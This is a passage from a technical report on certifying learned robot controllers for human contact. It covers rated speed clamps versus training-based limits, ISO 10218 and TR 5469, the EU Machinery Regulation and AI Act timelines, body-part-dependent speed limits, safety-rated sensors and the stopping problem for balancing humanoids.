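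The argument holds only if the clamp, or a safety function behind it, meets a reliability requirement. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO 10218-2:2025 makes reduced speed, at most 250 millimetres per second, a mandatory safety function with a default performance level of d. A training penalty has no sensors or circuits whose failure rate an engineer could calculate, so it cannot have a performance level.

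Some networks have a built-in speed limit. If a network's last step limits each of three velocity components to between −0.25 and 0.25 metres per second, the network cannot output a speed above about 0.43 metres per second, however it is trained. An assessor can check that step separately, so it is effectively a clamp inside the network. Software tools can also prove limits on the outputs of some small networks, but each retraining requires a new proof. Proving a force limit is harder because the force also depends on the robot's arm and the person's hand it touches.

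The clamp argument also covers only speed, so the certificate stays valid after retraining only if the tools and objects stay within what the integrator tested.

### AI inside and outside a safety function

The main international document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It covers three uses of AI, which the table matches to the two designs.

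| Use of AI | Example | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | A network that the maker relies on to keep contact forces low | Limit in the objective |
| In equipment that non-AI safety functions keep safe | A learned controller behind a rated speed limit | Clamp |
| As a tool for developing safety functions | A program that searches for dangerous contacts before engineers set the limits | Either |

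A robot with both designs, like the one in the screw handovers, belongs in the second row if its maker's safety claim relies on the clamp alone. If the claim also relies on the training, the network is part of the safety function.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into classes by how far they can comply with existing safety standards, and into usage levels by their final effect on the system. It then compares the risk of each combination. A clamped controller is outside the safety function as long as it cannot access the safety settings and sensors, though it still affects how often the function has to act.

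Compliance is easier to show for a model based on well-understood science. An engineer can check a network that estimates the weight in the gripper from motor torques against known physics, but no comparable theory describes how a camera image should become a motion. ISO/IEC note that for functions built with machine learning it is "difficult to explain why they behave in a particular manner". The verification problems they list include the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and the difficulty of isolating one behaviour. This last problem supports the premise that no separate part of the network contains the limit.

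TR 5469's remedies include a supervision function "to control the behaviour of a system to within safe limits", which is essentially a clamp. They also include statistical evaluation, so the document doesn't reject learned safety functions outright. However, it notes that established safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

TR 5469 does not support a maker who argues that a controller trained to move gently is inherently safe, like a robot too weak to hurt anyone. It follows the usual three steps of risk reduction (inherently safe design, then protective devices, then information for users) and provides methods only for the second. The argument is also unconvincing because a change in lighting may make the controller less gentle, but it would not make a weak motor stronger.

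ISO and IEC are developing a three-part successor to TR 5469, the TS 22440 series. Part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses of AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, and users will apply it alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until Part 1 is available, an assessor who wants to approve a learned safety function has TR 5469's advice but no agreed requirements to apply.

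### When EU law requires an outside assessor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to anyone who manufactures a machine, including integrators who build robot applications and companies that build them for their own use. Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but a third party must assess machines in six categories listed in Part A of Annex I, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms.

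Two of the six categories concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with such systems built in, but "in respect only of those systems", so the outside assessor has to examine the learned safety system but not the rest of the robot.

A learned controller behind a conventional clamp falls into neither category, because the clamp performs the safety function and contains no machine learning. A clamp sold separately as a logic unit for safety functions comes under Part B of the annex, which has its own assessment procedures. If the manufacturer relies on the controller's training to keep contact forces low, the controller performs a safety function and probably belongs in Part A.

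The Machinery Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also networks that learn during development and then stay fixed. Most machine-learning systems in use are of the fixed kind, so the narrower reading would exclude them.

The wording of the European Union's regulation favours the narrower reading. The safety requirements in Annex III oblige manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, which makes little sense for a network that never changes. But the reasons for listing a category in Part A favour the broader reading. They include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and both apply to a fixed network that decides how hard a robot may press. A manufacturer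 who relies on such a network would be wise to involve an outside assessor, even if the narrower reading proves correct.

The regulation would still cover a fixed network on the narrower reading. Its indicative list of safety components includes software that ensures safety functions, whether or not the software learns, and its requirements for control systems apply to every machine.

### The rules for control systems

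Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains the requirements that matter most for learned controllers, including one for all control systems that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". If a network misjudges the height of a worker's palm and requests 0.40 metres per second, the mistake only causes a delay when a working clamp holds the robot to a safe limit, but it can injure the hand when there is no clamp. The rule doesn't prescribe a clamp, but a manufacturer without any separate limit would have to show that the network makes no dangerous mistakes.

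Section 1.2.1 also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the machine's learning phase. A clamp can meet this requirement by storing its limit where the controller cannot alter it. If a controller has a limit only in its objective and keeps learning while in use, every update can change how hard it presses, which is very difficult to reconcile with the rule.

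Three further requirements apply to self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy:

- **Limits on actions.** The control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- **Records.** Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must provide for keeping the data for one year.
- **Correction.** It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

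Position limits can keep the robot inside its movement space. Keeping it to its task is harder, because a clamp on speed does not stop it from picking up a knife when that isn't part of the job. This matters most for a robot that uses a vision-language-action model to attempt whatever a worker asks. The manufacturer can define the task as handling certain objects in a certain area, but then needs a way to prevent the robot from picking up anything else.

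A clamp makes records easier to interpret, because a log of the requested speed, the limit and the corrected speed shows what the clamp did and why. If a network is the safety system, the manufacturer can log its inputs and outputs, but these won't explain why the network pressed too hard. A separate rule requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, so an investigator could at least identify the network that was running.

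### Retraining after delivery

A factory that retrains a controller it has already bought may take on the manufacturer's duties under the European Union's regulation. This happens if the retraining is a "substantial modification", a category that includes digital changes. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. That hazard or risk must also require either protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

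Retraining by the factory should not be a substantial modification if it stays within the limits set by the clamp and the permitted objects, and the integrator tested the worst contact those limits allow, because it requires no new protective device. It probably is a substantial modification if the original robot relied on its training to limit impacts and the retrained version hits hard enough to need a new speed-limiting safety function.

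The definition excludes retraining that the manufacturer planned, but the original risk assessment has to cover any foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. That is much easier with a clamp, because the manufacturer can assess contacts at the highest speed the clamp allows without predicting what future versions of the controller will do.

Under the regulation, an assembly that lacks only the software for its intended application already counts as machinery. An integrator who supplies an otherwise complete robot cell and uploads the learned controller a month later therefore cannot treat the cell as unfinished in the meantime.

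Machines placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 may stay there. But an integrator who buys an arm in 2026 and completes the application in February 2027 should expect the new regulation to cover the application, because the application is a new machine.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it classifies an AI system in a machine as high-risk if the system is a safety component or the product itself, and the law on that product requires third-party assessment. Whether third-party assessment is required depends on Part A of the Machinery Regulation and on the unresolved meaning of "self-evolving".

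The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the first condition with effect from 27 July 2026. A component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the system's provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals, which explain the law, exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation. A controller whose only stated purpose is to hand over screws therefore does not fulfil a safety function.

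The controller can still be a safety component, because the definition also covers any component "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety of persons". Whether a controller failure does so through excessive force depends on the design. It need not if a rated clamp keeps contact forces within the limits, but if training alone keeps the forces low, a failure can directly injure someone. A manufacturer without a clamp therefore cannot avoid the definition simply by describing the controller as automation.

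The Digital Omnibus also changed which law contains the requirements. Originally, a manufacturer with high-risk AI in a machine would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Now only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to such systems, including the rule that classifies them. The European Commission has to add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that legislators have empowered it to adopt. Eurogip, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two.

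| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in its own Annex III, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in products, and the AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

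The high-risk rules for products were originally due in August 2027. The new requirements for machinery have to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and incident reporting, but the Machinery Regulation may apply for up to 18 months without these requirements. During that time, a learned safety function still has to meet section 1.2.1 and, if it counts as self-evolving, pass third-party assessment, though the assessor will have less detailed rules to apply.

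### Is ISO 10218:2025 in the Official Journal?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* added both parts to the list of harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. According to IBF Solutions, the listing had been in doubt because of an unresolved copyright question following a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A robot application that follows the standards is now presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

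This listing lasts only 135 days, because it falls under the old Machinery Directive and the Commission's decision repeals the directive's whole list on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission expected to publish a first list under the new regulation before the end of 2026. That list was expected to carry over the vast majority of the existing standards, some with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements.

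The restrictions could matter a lot for learned controllers. In October, Commission officials illustrated possible restrictions with a standard for two-roll mills, which process plastics and rubber. The example listed section 1.2.1 among the requirements that the standard might not fully cover. If the Commission restricts ISO 10218 in the same way, following it will still help an integrator with force limits and stopping functions, but it will not create a full presumption that the control system meets section 1.2.1. The integrator will need other evidence for the parts of that section the presumption doesn't cover.

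New standards are meant to fill this gap. In January 2025 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on machines with self-evolving behaviour or self-evolving safety functions. These were among the priority standards due by 20 January 2026, but CEN and CENELEC did not finish all the priority standards on time. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) sets a deadline of January 2034 for other new standards.

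### The United States

ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American adoption of ISO 10218, is a voluntary standard. A robot maker does not need OSHA's approval to sell an arm, with or without a clamp. OSHA regulates employers, so its rules mainly affect the factory that uses the robot.

OSHA has no regulation specific to robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on the general duty clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A published standard can help show that an industry recognises a hazard or that an employer's precautions were reasonable.

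The biomechanical limits are mostly meant to prevent pain, while the general duty clause concerns death and serious harm. An employer could therefore let a robot exceed a limit for the hand without clearly breaching the clause, although contracts and company rules may still require the employer to follow R15.06.

An American employer can reject a robot that has no rated limit, but would usually do so because of R15.06, an insurer or company policy. The United States has no rule equivalent to the EU's compulsory outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions. The certification argument still matters there, because an employer who has to explain an injury can point to a tested speed limit much more easily than to a training objective.

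### Hazards that a clamp does not cover

Critics can object that a clamp lets a manufacturer avoid scrutiny of a controller that is dangerous in other ways. A speed clamp on the arm does not prevent the gripper from opening at the wrong moment, which can drop a 3-kilogram casting that lands with about 29 joules after falling one metre. The controller could also pick up a blade or block a worker's way out while staying within the clamp's speed limit.

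The law covers these hazards. Section 1.2.1 requires that the machine not drop or eject any piece it holds, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must include the whole machine and foreseeable misuse. But with a conventional clamp, the manufacturer generally does this assessment alone, because the rules on self-evolving systems require an outside assessor only if the learned part performs a safety function. The controller therefore gets less outside scrutiny in the design that limits force most reliably.

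The objection is a good reason to limit what people infer from a clamp's certificate, but not to leave the clamp out. A manufacturer can deal with much of the problem by listing every hazard alongside the measure that controls it. For example, the risk of a falling casting might call for a gripper that stays closed when it loses power and an interlock that keeps the gripper from opening above a certain height. Where only the controller prevents the harm, the manufacturer needs evidence about the controller itself.

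### Credit for a good objective

Supporters of training-based limits can rightly reply that a good objective means the clamp has to act less often, which can greatly reduce the risk if the clamp fails. Suppose a factory tests the clamp once a year and it fails at a random time between tests. On average, the fault goes unnoticed for six months. A controller that exceeds the limit every hour will almost certainly do so during that time, while one that exceeds it once every ten years has only about a 5% chance, which makes an unchecked blow about 20 times less likely.

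Modern safety functions test themselves far more often than once a year, which shortens the dangerous period for both controllers. The better controller still carries less risk and causes fewer stops.

But an integrator should not use this benefit to justify a less reliable safety function. The 5% figure is based on the controller's past behaviour, and the controller may behave differently after retraining or when the factory's lighting changes. If the integrator has also weakened the safety function, both protections can then be worse than assumed in the assessment. The integrator should therefore train the controller well but design the safety function as if the training had failed.

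### Certifying a learned safety function on statistics

Some people argue that assessors should accept statistical evidence for learned safety functions. Engineers already use statistics to rate hardware, and no safety function is perfectly reliable. A learned function may also protect people in ways a simple rule cannot, for instance by recognising a hand partly hidden under a sleeve, so refusing to certify such functions could leave workers with cruder protection.

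The EU Machinery Regulation allows self-evolving safety functions if an outside assessor examines them. TR 5469 and the planned TS 22440 series both cover AI inside safety functions. What evidence an assessor should accept is still an open question.

A manufacturer needs about 300,000 hours of testing without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours, the highest rate allowed at performance level b. A fleet of 100 robots running continuously could complete those hours in about four months. Performance level d requires at least ten times as many hours. Statistical evidence is therefore most practical for weak robots, or for a learned function that adds protection to a conventional one.

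Those hours would support only the tested version under the tested conditions. Hardware ratings also depend on conditions such as temperature and load, but engineers usually know which conditions matter and can specify them. With a network, engineers may not realise that a condition matters until the network fails. ISO/IEC add that continuous learning undermines earlier verification, because the function gradually moves away from the tested behaviour.

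A reasonable rule would be to certify a fixed version of the learned safety function for a narrow set of conditions, require new evidence after retraining, and require the robot to stop when it detects that it is outside those conditions. A fixed upper limit on speed and force could still protect people if the learned function made a mistake.

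## Choosing the limit from what the robot sees

A robot that cannot detect which part of a person it might hit has to limit its speed as if every contact would be with the face. For the Panda arm without a gripper, this means a top speed of about 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if something could trap the person's head. In a comparison by Zanella and colleagues, the 0.15 limit is 10% or less of the speed the arm could use for nine of the twelve body regions if it could detect which one it might hit.

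Their baseline is generous because it assumes that the body part can recoil and that the robot's effective mass in the direction of contact is known, and it averages the permitted speed over many postures and directions. The 0.15 figure uses ISO's fixed mass instead. The comparison therefore reflects both an unknown body region and a cruder estimate of the arm's mass, which is why even the face gets only 70% of its baseline speed. When both sides of the comparison use the fixed mass, the permitted speed for the face is 11% of that for the free hand and 19% of that for the chest.

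The next table uses the fixed mass and the contact model's speeds to show how the Panda's limit rises as the integrator rules out contacts.

| Contacts that remain possible | Panda speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Any region, trapped or free | 0.10 |
| Any region, free only | 0.15 |
| Below the neck, trapped or free | 0.22 |
| Below the neck, free only | 0.47 |
| Trunk, arms and hands, free only | 0.80 |
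| Hands, free only | 1.39 |

Most of these steps don't require the robot to recognise anything. A bench can keep the arm away from people's legs, and an open layout can remove the surfaces that trap hands. Recognition helps most in the last step. It helps much less where a fixture could trap a hand, because the permitted speed there is only 0.22 metres per second even if the robot identifies the hand with certainty.

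### Adapting to distance

The simplest adaptive systems change the limit according to how far away the person is. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, add the speeds that the two modes allow:

v ≤ d / T + F_max / √(k × m_R)

d is the distance to the person, and T is the time the robot needs to stop. The first term is the SSM limit, and the second is the PFL limit for a trapped body part. The paper's example is a robot arm with an effective mass of 14 kilograms and a stopping time of half a second, approaching someone's upper arm. At a distance of 10 centimetres, SSM alone allows 0.20 metres per second and PFL alone allows 0.23. The combined rule allows 0.43, because the robot can slow to 0.23 before it reaches the person.

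The team tested the rule on an ABB YuMi, a small two-armed robot, with a 3D camera that sorted the points it recorded by body part. The robot's speed towards the person averaged 20% higher than with SSM alone and 460% higher than with PFL alone. The 460% figure is a poor guide to ordinary robots. The YuMi already met the PFL limits at full speed, so the team cut the limits to a tenth to make them restrict its speed, which slowed the PFL-only robot most. The cut probably also reduced the gain over SSM, because it shrank the term that the combined rule adds.

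When a person was within 5 centimetres of the robot, the camera could not reliably tell them apart, so the arm used PFL alone. Each calculation took about 120 milliseconds, in which a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 19 centimetres. The test version assumed that people stood still or moved slowly. Lucci and colleagues say that a real application would need a safety-rated device to measure the distance.

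### Adapting to the body part

In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), Svarny, Tesar and colleagues switched a KUKA LBR iiwa between full speed (1 metre per second), 0.42 metres per second and a stop. They located the worker using an ordinary depth camera and OpenPose, a neural network that finds joints and facial features in images.

The first step was to calculate how far away a person must be for the robot to stop in time. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 to brake, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.85 metres. The robot travels about 0.32 metres, so the total is 1.17 metres. A simple zone scanner measures from the robot's base, so its distance must also include the arm's reach of 0.8 metres.

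The team compared five arrangements in a pick-and-place task regularly interrupted by a worker. Measuring distance from the arm's moving parts to each part of the worker's body, and slowing the robot before stopping it, worked better than measuring from the robot's base. The fastest arrangement stopped the robot only when the worker's head came within 0.60 metres plus an allowance for the size of the head and the arm. For other body parts, it only slowed the robot.

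The reduced speed is less safe than it looks because the team derived it from the limit for free contact with the chest, which they treated as the worst case. With the mass they assumed, 11.95 kilograms, an arm moving at 0.42 metres per second would press a hand trapped on the table with about 400 newtons, nearly three times the quasi-static limit. Identifying the hand correctly doesn't prevent this if the system uses the limit for the wrong kind of contact.

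The limit has to suit every body part that could reach the arm before it has slowed down, not just the nearest one. The KUKA would have to slow from 1 metre per second to about 0.13 before hitting a face. With the reaction and braking times above, it would have to start slowing when the head was about 1.1 metres away, and a worker's head is seldom much more than a metre from their hands.

The SARA shield does this by calculating where each body part could be. Thumm and colleagues tested it on a real arm with a sharp-edged tool. The arm covered 94% of the path it would have covered without a shield, compared with 56% for a system that stopped before any contact. Both systems relied on motion capture.

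However, their 0.11-joule limit for the face, taken from a 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2, is too high. Using ISO's stiffness for the face, a trapped face that absorbed 0.11 joules would be subjected to about 128 newtons, twice the 65-newton limit. The energy corresponding to 65 newtons is 0.028 joules.

Some systems also estimate the direction of contact, because an arm's effective mass depends on it. Lucci and colleagues use the line from each point on the arm to each point on the person as the direction. Thumm and colleagues object that this direction is not really known in advance, and the directional energy clamps described earlier have the same weakness. The camera may supply the distance, the body part and the direction, and an error in any of them can raise the limit.

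### Mistaking a face for a hand

Suppose a Panda has a rated clamp that enforces whatever speed limit a neural network selects. A worker bends down to look at a part, and the network mistakes the worker's face for a free hand, so it sets the limit to 1.39 metres per second. The clamp enforces that limit correctly, and the arm hits the worker's face at that speed.

For the face, the stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre and the reduced mass is 2.45 kilograms, so the peak force is:

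1.39 × √(75,000 × 2.45) ≈ 600 N

This is about nine times the limit for the face. If the head were against a post and could not recoil, the force would be about 900 newtons. The linear spring model is not reliable so far above the pain threshold, so these figures only indicate the scale of the error. A quick reaction would not help either, because the control system cannot reduce the force in the first phase of an impact, as *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, explains.

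No part of the clamp failed in this example. Its performance level describes how reliably it compares the arm's speed with the limit, not whether the limit is right. Once the network chooses the limit, the network is part of the safety function, which is only as reliable as that choice. The same applies to distance. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 links SSM more explicitly to functional safety requirements than the 2016 specification did.

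Image recognition is usually far less accurate than this task requires. If a face comes within the arm's reach ten times an hour and the network mislabels one face in 10,000, it selects a dangerous limit once every 1,000 hours. PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so this error rate is a thousand times too high, even though not every wrong limit leads to a blow. Checking more video frames is of limited help, because a network that misreads a face behind a welding visor in one frame will probably misread it in the others.

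Ordinary design choices can make such errors more dangerous. Svarny and colleagues discarded OpenPose detections with a confidence below 0.6 because many were false alarms. They chose the threshold by running the network on a scene with nobody in it. The threshold prevents needless stops, but if a partly hidden head scores 0.55, the system ignores it and lets the arm move faster.

### What safety-rated sensors detect

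Several 3D sensors have safety ratings, but for simpler tasks than identifying which body part is in front of the robot. Some of these ratings use safety integrity levels (SIL), where SIL 2 corresponds roughly to performance level (PL) d and SIL 1 to PL b or c.

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) covers the ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair. The certified function is to detect whether people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size are in a protective zone. The sensor responds in the same way to a hand, a head or a box. Its rated frequency of dangerous failures is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 760 years.

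SICK, a German sensor maker, rates its safeVisionary2 camera at PL c for protective fields up to 4 metres away. The American testing company UL has certified Sensory Robotics' SR-1, which Vision Systems Design describes as slowing the robot as a person approaches. Veo offered a similar system, FreeMove, at PL d, Category 3.

Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces SIL 1 certification for a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people in a critical zone and stop the machine.

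| Product | Rating | What the sensor or system establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonair ADAR | PL d, Category 2, SIL 2 | Something large enough is in the zone |
| SICK safeVisionary2 | PL c, SIL 1 | Something is in the 3D field |
| Sensory Robotics SR-1 | UL-certified | How close a person or object is |
| Invanta camera sensor | SIL 1 | A person is in the zone |

None of these ratings covers telling a face from a hand. Invanta's certificate shows that an assessor can accept AI in a safety function, but only to answer a yes-or-no question, and only at the lowest SIL. A robot that sets its speed by body part would need to identify every visible part correctly and have a way to handle the hidden ones.

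Larger projects have not yet been certified. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (June 2026) reported that TÜV Rheinland was inspecting NVIDIA's robot safety computer and software for certification readiness. NVIDIA says Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is using them in its own system for detecting people.

Standards for these sensors are also incomplete. DGUV notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective sensors, mentions 3D systems but does not specify how to position their detection zones. DGUV's test principle for person detection systems, in force since February, defines them as systems that distinguish people from objects by shape (DGUV, 2026). It does not require them to distinguish one part of the body from another.

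### Avoiding the question

An integrator who cannot rely on recognition can set a fixed limit based on the worst-case contact. Zanella and colleagues say that many smaller companies prefer this because it is simple and cheap. However, it makes the robot slower. A 60-centimetre movement takes 4 seconds at 0.15 metres per second, but less than half a second at 1.39 metres per second.

Keeping heads out of the robot's reach usually gives a better compromise. A screen or a position limit can do this permanently, and a rated sensor can do it when needed. *Design for Industry 3D time-of-flight sensor makes cobots safer* describes using the SICK camera this way. The robot's force settings suit hands and arms, and the robot stops if the camera detects anything at head height. The camera therefore doesn't have to recognise a head. A raised hand also stops the robot, which is unnecessary but harmless.

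The arrangement fails if a head can reach the arm without crossing the field, such as when someone crouches beside the bench, so the integrator has to cover those routes too. A single camera at PL c may also fall short of the required level, although two cameras can reach PL d, according to the distributor Electromag's page *SaveVisionary2 safety camera*.

Redundant sensing helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons. For example, an unusual helmet may confuse a network, but its appearance doesn't affect an ultrasonic sensor. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* describes the ADAR as an independent layer beneath cameras and AI, not a replacement for them.

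The integrator also has to decide which sensor takes priority when their outputs conflict. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype whose network distinguishes people from automated vehicles, so that the robot slows for a person but keeps its speed for a vehicle. Conventional motion detection is added to catch people the network might miss. Because motion detection also picks up passing vehicles, always giving it priority would make the robot slow for them and lose the benefit of the network. But if the network can override motion detection, the robot won't slow for a person whom the network mistakes for a vehicle. Fraunhofer IKS calls the safety of AI components an open issue.

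### Letting the network only lower the limit

A learned system can still make the robot gentler without becoming part of the safety function. The integrator sets a limit that does not depend on the network, and the clamp uses the lower of the two:

speed limit = min(rated limit, learned limit)

If the rated limit is 0.15 metres per second and the network misclassifies a face as a hand, it outputs a limit of 1.39, but the clamp keeps the limit at 0.15 and the force stays at 65 newtons. The clamp always takes the lower of the two numbers, so no valid output from the network can raise the limit above the rated one, even after retraining. The clamp has to treat a missing or invalid number as zero or ignore it. An assessor then does not need to know how often the network is wrong and can concentrate on the rated limit, the sensors behind it and the clamp's one-line rule.

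This design cannot make the robot faster than its rated limit, so how fast the robot can run depends on the layout and the rated sensors. For example, an integrator could use a rated distance sensor to allow full speed when nobody is near, and a rated field at head height to allow 0.22 metres per second at the bench. The network could then reduce the speed to 0.10 metres per second when it sees a worker leaning in, before the worker's head enters the field and stops the robot. Any stop would then be less abrupt, and the robot might not have to stop at all.

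Slowing the robot also has to make it safer. This is nearly always true for an arm bolted to a bench, but not when the arm is backing away from a hand it has trapped, so the network should not be able to slow that retreat.

Learned perception can also help choose the rated limits, provided it does so before the robot runs. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a system that tracks people in a robot cell, maps where they spend their time and proposes new protective zones and speeds. The laser scanner already in the cell remains the safeguard. An engineer can check a proposed zone against the required stopping distance before using it, which would be impossible if a network picked the limit a tenth of a second before contact.

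In the risk assessment, the integrator must not assume that the network will lower the limit. Suppose the rated limit is safe for a blunt gripper, and the integrator relies on the network to lower it whenever the robot picks up a screwdriver. If the network misses the screwdriver, the clamp correctly enforces a limit that is too high for the tip. Relying on the network in this way gives it a safety function again, even though it can only lower the limit.

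## Robots that balance and robots in homes

Clamps and safety functions rely on a robot becoming less dangerous when it slows down or loses power. This is true of an arm bolted to a bench, because brakes lock its joints. But a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright, and it may have to move a leg quickly to avoid falling on someone. In a home, that person may be a child or someone frail, while the biomechanical limits come from tests on healthy adults.

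### Why a humanoid has no simple stop

A standing humanoid behaves like a pole balanced on its end. Suppose its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, and the motors stop correcting its balance when it is leaning 5 degrees past its balance point. In a simple pendulum model, the lean reaches 30 degrees about three-quarters of a second later. Locking the joints at that point does not prevent the fall, because the robot then topples in one piece.

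A speed clamp on the legs can cause a fall by itself. To stop itself tipping forward, the robot has to put a foot down far enough ahead of its centre of mass. In the same model, that distance is:

step distance = v × √(h / g)

Here v is the forward speed of the centre of mass, h is its height and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. If a push leaves the centre of mass moving at 0.6 metres per second, the foot has to land 18 centimetres ahead of it. Suppose the foot starts 20 centimetres behind and the step takes 0.4 seconds, in which the centre of mass moves another 24 centimetres. The foot then has to travel 62 centimetres, at an average of more than 1.5 metres per second. A clamp that limits the foot to 0.25 metres per second would let it travel only 10 centimetres in that time, and the robot would fall even though the clamp worked correctly.

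Clamping only the arms is safer, but it doesn't account for the speed of the body. If the robot walks towards a person at 0.5 metres per second while extending its arm towards them at 0.25, its hand approaches them at 0.75. Some robots also swing their arms to keep their balance, so a tight clamp on the arms can make them less steady.

The certification argument for clamps is weaker for robots that balance. An assessor can ignore a bolted arm's learned controller because the safety function works whatever the controller outputs. During a stop, a walking robot's legs, balance sensors and balance controller all have to keep working until the robot is stable. If the balance controller is learned, it performs part of the safety function. A maker could have a separate conventional controller take over for the stop, but that controller would have to recover from whatever posture and speed the robot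 had reached under the learned one.

### The energy of a fall

When the centre of mass of a 65-kilogram robot drops 0.9 metres, the fall releases:

65 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 570 J

In ISO's contact model, a hand stores about 0.5 joules in its tissue at its transient limit of 280 newtons. The falling robot releases that much energy before its centre of mass drops one millimetre. The pelvis can store about 2.6 joules, more than any other region in the 2016 table, but the fall releases about 220 times that.

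The 570 joules are all the energy a fall releases, while the 0.5 joules are what one patch of tissue absorbs in a permitted blow to the hand, so a fall is not necessarily a thousand times as harmful. The floor and the robot's frame absorb much of the energy, and the robot may miss the person or only brush against them. Motors that still have power can also slow the descent. In the model, force rises with the square root of energy, so 1,100 times the energy would mean 33 times the force. Still, if a person's tissue absorbed 1% of the fall's energy, that 5.7 joules would exceed the transient limit for every body region.

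The comparison also omits some things that make a fall worse. A walking robot already has kinetic energy, and anything it carries adds to the total. The robot may land on someone's head or trunk instead of a hand, and it may stay there, because it cannot get up with its power off. It weighs about 640 newtons, and if half of that rests on someone's chest, the force is more than twice the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons.

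### Sitting down before switching off

One solution is to bring the robot into a stable posture before cutting the power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists a Category 1 stop among the features of Digit, Agility's warehouse humanoid, which keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and then removes the power. Stop categories are unrelated to the hardware categories in ISO 13849-1. Digit also has a safety controller that meets PL d.

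Earlier versions of Digit had much less protection. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, a remote emergency stop was the only functional safety the robot had when it reached its third generation.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. The company says the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In the promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

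A seated robot has much less height to fall from, but sitting down takes time. If it takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres before the robot is seated. A robot 1.7 metres tall could also fall its full length towards them, so the sensors would have to detect the person almost 5 metres away, even without allowing for delays. That may be practical in a warehouse aisle, but it would not work for handing someone a screw, because the robot would sit down before the person reached it.

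### Standards for robots that need active balance

The international safety standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026. Committee members comment on the text at this stage, and a wider vote normally follows before publication. A parallel European project began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

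The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only to workplaces that prohibit or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose travel is solely under an operator's control, such as a humanoid that a person steers remotely at all times.

ISO's published scope for its balancing-robot standard covers all significant hazards but lists no force or pressure limits by body region. In ISO 10218, those limits are in Part 2, which deals with applications. ISO also plans a Part 2 for balancing robots, which would be the natural place for contact limits. Since the series is about industrial robots, any such limits would be for people at work, not for children at home.

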